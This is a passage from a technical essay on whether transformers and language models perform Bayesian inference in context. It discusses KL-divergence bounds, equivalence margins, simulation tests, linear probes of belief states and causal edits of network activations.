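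In tests on coin tosses, Chlon and colleagues mixed a uniform distribution, with 1% weight, into each model's probabilities to avoid values near zero. After 256 tosses, the KL divergence from the Bayesian reference was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. The models' predictions were also closer to the reference than to the raw frequencies, especially in short contexts, where raw frequencies give unseen outcomes a probability of zero. The divergences are small compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair toss, but they are about seven and four times the reference's own regret after 256 tosses, the loss of about 0.003 bits that remains from not knowing the bias.

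## How much agreement justifies calling a network Bayesian

Falck and colleagues call in-context learning in language models non-Bayesian because it fails a test of coherence, while Agarwal and colleagues call small transformers Bayesian because their predictions are close to the exact Bayesian ones. The two groups tested different networks and also use the word "Bayesian" differently. The word can stand for at least four claims, listed here in order of strength.

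| Claim | Evidence it needs | A predictor that meets this claim but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal loss | Average loss close to the Bayes risk on tasks from the training prior | One that is badly wrong in one context in a thousand |
| Matching predictions | Small distance from the reference in nearly all contexts that the training prior produces | A table with the right answer for each of those contexts |
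| Matching under change | Small distance when the source or sequence length changes, even where the reference is wrong | A larger table that also covers the changed contexts |
| Posterior computation | Internal states that determine the posterior, change as Bayes' rule requires and drive the predictions | – |

The line between a table and a computation isn't sharp. A table of every coin sequence of up to 32 tosses would need about 8.6 billion entries, but one indexed by the numbers of ones and tosses needs only 561. A program that keeps these two counts and looks up the answer never writes out a distribution over biases. Yet the counts determine the posterior exactly, and updating them after each toss updates the posterior. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic* because it keeps everything in the context that is relevant to the task. Whether the program performs Bayesian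 inference depends on whether a sufficient statistic counts as a representation of the posterior or an explicit distribution is required.

### The argument from low loss

Written out in full, the argument from a low loss to "performs Bayesian inference" has six steps:

1. On new tasks from the training prior, the network's average log loss is only slightly above the reference's. This is a measurement.
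2. The average KL divergence from the reference to the network is therefore small. This follows from the log-loss identity.
3. The two predictions are therefore close in most contexts that the prior produces. This also follows, within limits that the next part works out.
4. The predictions are also close in contexts that the prior makes rare or impossible. This doesn't follow, because such contexts add almost nothing to the average loss.
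5. The network's internal states contain the posterior in a usable form. This doesn't follow either, since different computations can give the same predictions.
6. The network updates these states by Bayes' rule and predicts from them. This doesn't follow even from step 5, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

The deduction therefore stops after step 3. A defender can still argue that posterior computation is the best explanation of a close match. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their network can't have memorised 20! bijections, so it must compute its answers. That rules out a lookup table, but crossing off the symbols already used and dividing the probability equally among the rest also gives the exact answer, and is much simpler than averaging over bijections. As with the coin, whether this counts as inference about bijections is a matter of definition.

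### What an average allows

If a network's mean KL divergence from the reference is 0.001 nats, then by Pinsker's inequality the mean total variation distance is at most √(0.001/2) ≈ 0.022. The probabilities that the network and the reference assign to any event therefore differ on average by at most about two percentage points.

The divergence in a single context can be much larger than the average. Because divergence is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it can reach 100 times its mean in at most 1% of contexts. An average of 0.001 nats therefore allows a divergence of 0.1 nats in up to 1% of contexts. If the correct probability is 0.5, this corresponds to a prediction of 0.29. The same average also allows a divergence of 1 nat in one context in a thousand, which corresponds to a prediction of 0.035.

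The contexts where a network predicts badly may have something important in common, such as coming from coins that almost always land the same way. Under the uniform prior, one coin in 129 gives a 1 on every one of its first 128 tosses, and the correct probability of another 1 is then 129/130, or 0.992. A network that answered 0.88 would have a divergence of 0.098 nats in that context, but this would add less than 0.0008 nats to the average divergence at that length.

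Researchers can guard against this by reporting high percentiles of the divergence and separate averages for groups of contexts chosen beforehand, such as long runs of one symbol. The number of test contexts limits what they can conclude. If none of 2,000 random contexts is bad, the true share of bad contexts could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

Small errors also add up along a sequence. A divergence of 0.001 nats per prediction totals 1 nat over 1,000 predictions. The reference then assigns a typical sequence about 2.7 times as much probability as the network does.

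### Setting a margin in advance

No single threshold suits every task. After 5 ones in 32 tosses, the predictions for the uniform and Jeffreys priors are only 0.0005 bits apart, so a network 0.005 bits from one of them could not be matched to either. In the rotation problem, after three consistent pairs, a predictor that considers only random bijections is 3.6 bits from the reference, so an error of 0.005 bits would be negligible.

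Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they compare a generic drug with the original. They fix an *equivalence margin* before the trial and accept the drug only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Regulators commonly set the margin at 80% to 125% for the ratio of average absorption. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small trial would often miss one.

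For a neural predictor, the margin can be set as the stricter of two limits. The first is a quarter of the distance from the reference to the nearest rival algorithm on the planned test contexts, following the earlier working rule for separating rivals. The second comes from the earlier result that acting on an approximate prediction loses at most √(2 KL) in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a researcher can accept a loss of 0.01, the mean divergence should therefore be below 0.01²/2 = 0.00005 nats.

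For coins with uniformly distributed biases and 256 predictions, the Jeffreys predictor is about 0.2 bits from the reference in total, so the limit based on rival predictors is 0.05 bits. The limit based on loss is 0.00005 nats per prediction, or 0.018 bits in total. Feder and Urbanke's coin transformer, at 0.0031 bits in total, would easily meet both limits. This only illustrates the method, because nobody fixed the margin before the experiment. Matching under change needs its own margin, since the rivals' distances and the losses may both differ there.

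### Three current positions

Agarwal and colleagues call a model "functionally Bayesian" if its predictions have the correct entropy at every position. Entropy alone is too weak a criterion, as an earlier example showed, but the definition can be extended to require that the full distributions match. Any architecture can be tested against this stricter criterion. Meeting it is also enough for a user who wants a fast substitute for a slow Bayesian calculation, at least on the kind of data tested.

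However, the paper goes further and treats a low entropy error as strong evidence for Bayesian *computation*, and it supports this claim with results from inside the network. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold. This shows that the predictions depend on every layer, but it doesn't show that the layers hold a posterior. The paper also reports that the first layer's keys, the vectors that attention compares with its queries, are closer to perpendicular than random vectors are. It gives their mean absolute cosine as 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the mean for independent random directions in that many dimensions is about 0.058, so the real difference seems to be much smaller.

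Feder and Urbanke are more cautious, although their tests under changed conditions were harder to pass. They write that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." They propose a mechanism that others could test by looking for its two parts in a trained network. Attention would select and add up sufficient statistics, and the feed-forward layers would turn these into a prediction that suits the prior. For a Markov chain with independent rows, the statistics would be how often each symbol has followed the current one, and the feed-forward layers would apply the add-one rule.

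Falck and colleagues treat coherence as the minimum requirement. They describe a drug trial with 100 patients in which a company uses a language model halfway through to simulate the remaining 50. Since the order of the patients carries no information, the forecast for a patient should not depend on whom the model simulates first. If it does, the company can't tell how much of the model's uncertainty would disappear with data from more patients.

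As earlier examples showed, a coherent predictor can have the wrong prior, and one that closely matches the reference on single predictions can still drift from it over a long continuation. That drift matters to someone who simulates whole populations but not to someone who needs only the next prediction. Stating the prior, the range of contexts and the size of the error would be clearer than arguing over whether to call such a network Bayesian.

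### The same dispute in cognitive science

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis criticised Bayesian theories of the mind as "just-so stories". They argued that researchers could adjust the prior, the likelihood and the loss function until a model fitted almost any behaviour, and that they seldom compared these models with simpler non-Bayesian ones that might fit as well.

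Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in the same year that critics should distinguish the Bayesian framework from particular models within it. Experiments can refute a model, but the framework is a way to build models and should be judged by how useful they are. They also said that most such models describe the problem people face and its ideal solution, and aren't meant to show that people behave optimally or that the brain carries out the calculation.

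The complaint about adjustable priors barely applies to networks trained on synthetic tasks, because the researcher knows the training prior. It applies fully to language models, whose priors nobody knows. The complaint about missing comparisons applies to both kinds of network. If, as Griffiths and colleagues reply, a Bayesian model describes only the problem and its solution, then a good fit is no evidence about the mechanism.

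Wei Ji Ma, also in 2012, distinguished Bayesian behaviour from optimal behaviour, which both sides often conflated. A predictor that correctly updates a Beta(5, 5) prior is Bayesian but not optimal if the coins' biases are in fact uniformly distributed. Averaging two equally reliable measurements is optimal, but someone can do it without using probabilities or representing how reliable the measurements are. Ma therefore gave more weight to experiments in which the reliability of the evidence changes from trial to trial. The equivalent for networks is regression with a noise level that varies from prompt to prompt.

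### Can each system simulate the other?

Evidence that a network computes a posterior has to come from inside the network. Mikulik and colleagues looked for it by treating both the network and the Bayesian reference as machines whose state changes with each observation. For a coin, the reference's state is the number of heads and tails seen so far. The network's state was the content of its LSTM memory.

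Machine A simulates machine B if a fixed translation from B's states into A's remains correct after every input and preserves the outputs. If each can simulate the other, the two are computationally equivalent. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network for each translation, then measured the error in the translated states and in the outputs computed from them. They did this for 14 tasks, with ten training runs each and 500 test episodes of 20 steps.

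Translation from the LSTM to the reference worked well, with small errors in both states and outputs, but translation in the other direction often gave noticeably wrong outputs. The researchers suspect that the LSTM keeps more information than it needs. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the reference the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states, in which case no translation from the counts can recover both.

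The successful translation, from LSTM states to counts, is less informative than it looks, because an LSTM that remembered every toss would also let a flexible translator work out the counts. The outputs would agree too, since the predictions already do. Consistent with this, the translated states were often as accurate for untrained LSTMs as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network preserves the input history by sending almost every history to a different state. The outputs did distinguish trained from untrained networks, but that is again evidence about predictions. Successful translation from counts to LSTM states would have shown that the network's state depends only on the information that determines the posterior.

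### Reading beliefs from activations

A *probe* is a simple model fitted to predict some quantity from a network's activations. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used linear probes on transformers trained on hidden Markov models to predict the *belief state*, the posterior over the current hidden state. One of the hidden Markov models had three hidden states, so each belief was a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs formed a fractal. A linear map from the 64 activations in the transformer's final layer reproduced the fractal closely.

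Another model produced two random bits followed by a third that was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. An observer who knows where each group of three begins gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the second bit, whatever the first bit was, but has to remember the first bit to predict the third. Different beliefs can therefore give the same next prediction. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the transformer closely followed those between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) but not those between the next predictions (R² = 0.31). So the transformer kept information that its next output didn't need, although the probe recovered this information only from the combined activations of all layers.

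A successful probe alone is weak evidence because the posterior is a function of the input. For example, the Laplace predictor's answer after a fixed number of coin tosses is a linear function of the tosses, so a linear probe could read it perfectly from a plain copy of the input. A plain copy would not be enough for the three-bit groups, because whether two bits differ is not a linear function of the bits. The probe's success is more informative in that case, though an untrained network might compute suitable functions by accident.

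A failed probe is also weak evidence. Agarwal and colleagues trained a Mamba network on hidden Markov models, and a linear probe of its final layer explained only 40% of the variation in the exact entropy, although the network's predictions had nearly the right entropy. Entropy is not a linear function of the belief, so a linear probe can miss it even when the layer encodes the belief.

Control probes rule out some alternative explanations for a good fit. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the probe mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The probe therefore wasn't flexible enough to produce the fractal from unrelated data, but activations that merely copied the input would pass the same control. Probing an untrained network shows how much of the fit comes from the architecture alone, and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) includes this comparison.

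Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, added further controls. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models and fitted linear probes to the activations at the later positions. At the best layer, the probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the beliefs. Part of this score did not come from tracking the hidden state, because probes could often recover much of the belief implied by the last few symbols even when the symbols in the prompt were independent of each other. But real sequences gave higher scores for most of the hidden Markov models. In two of the four families, the activations also contained clearly more information about the belief than the exact next-symbol probabilities did.

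Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the transformer uses the beliefs for Bayesian updating. Even a probe with excellent controls can't establish whether it does, because probing is only observational.

### Changing the beliefs

In a causal intervention, the researcher edits the activations to encode a different belief and checks whether the network's prediction changes as the new belief requires. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) applied this test to the three-state network that Shai and colleagues trained. It compared an ordinary least-squares probe with a ridge probe and with directions chosen directly for their effect on the output.

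| Directions | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error of the output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Chosen for their effect | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The least-squares probe read the beliefs most accurately, but edits along its directions had almost no effect. A short formula explains this. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

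weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the ridge penalty and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can receive a huge weight because of a tiny correlation. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, probably little more than rounding error, held 92% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. A penalty suppresses such directions.

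The other two methods found directions that did control the output, so the failure was in the probe rather than the network. But their success is limited evidence that the network computes a posterior. The edit took place at the network's final normalisation step, after which the network only converts activations into probabilities. In this hidden Markov model, the belief and the next-symbol probabilities also determine each other through a linear formula, so editing one edits the other.

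Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, ran a more demanding test. Their transformer learned to predict the joint output of two simulated agents that react to each other and have separate hidden states. The exact posterior splits into a separate belief about each agent. The researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with one from another sequence, left the other belief alone, and calculated the exact prediction for the new combination. Averaged over five training runs, the edit closed about 98% of the gap in KL divergence between no effect and full success. Mixtures of the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. A network that stored only finished predictions would have no obvious way to combine two beliefs. But the method did not work on every process they tried.

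Balcells and colleagues also edited beliefs in their language models, at the last ten positions of the prompt. Edits in the later layers moved the predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not move them towards the same target. The next-symbol probabilities are part of the information in a belief and could account for this effect, so the researchers also made edits that changed the belief but kept those probabilities fixed. These edits altered what probes could read in later layers, but it remains open whether they affect later predictions.

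*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) applied four increasingly strict requirements to a language model that recommends flights. The model has to infer a user's preferences from the flights the user chooses over five rounds. One version learned from the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant and another from the user's true choices. The first agreed with the assistant's best choice in 84% of cases and the second in 69%, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes also recovered the correct beliefs more accurately from the first version. But more accurate decoded beliefs were not associated with choice probabilities closer to the assistant's, so decoding alone was a poor guide to behaviour.

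Inserting a chosen prior about the user's preferences had a partly consistent effect on the version trained on the assistant's recommendations, but no single layer or position accounted for the effect. Transferring that version's beliefs to the other version increased the other version's agreement with the assistant, but not to the level of the first. The two versions therefore differed both in their beliefs and in how they turned beliefs into recommendations.

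Most of these experiments test whether a belief affects the next output, not whether the network updates it. A direct test would insert a belief, present another observation and check the prediction after that. In the two-state hidden Markov model used earlier, suppose a researcher resets the network's belief to even odds between the states after it has seen two ones. If the third symbol is also a one, a network that updates the inserted belief should assign a probability of 0.644 to a fourth one, while a network that ignores the edit should assign 0.717.

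The outcome would be easiest to interpret for a recurrent network, because its current state holds all the information it has about the past. A transformer can attend to the original symbols and recompute the belief from them. For a transformer, an output of 0.717 would show that the network doesn't pass the edited belief forward, but it could still compute the correct posterior from the symbols at every position.
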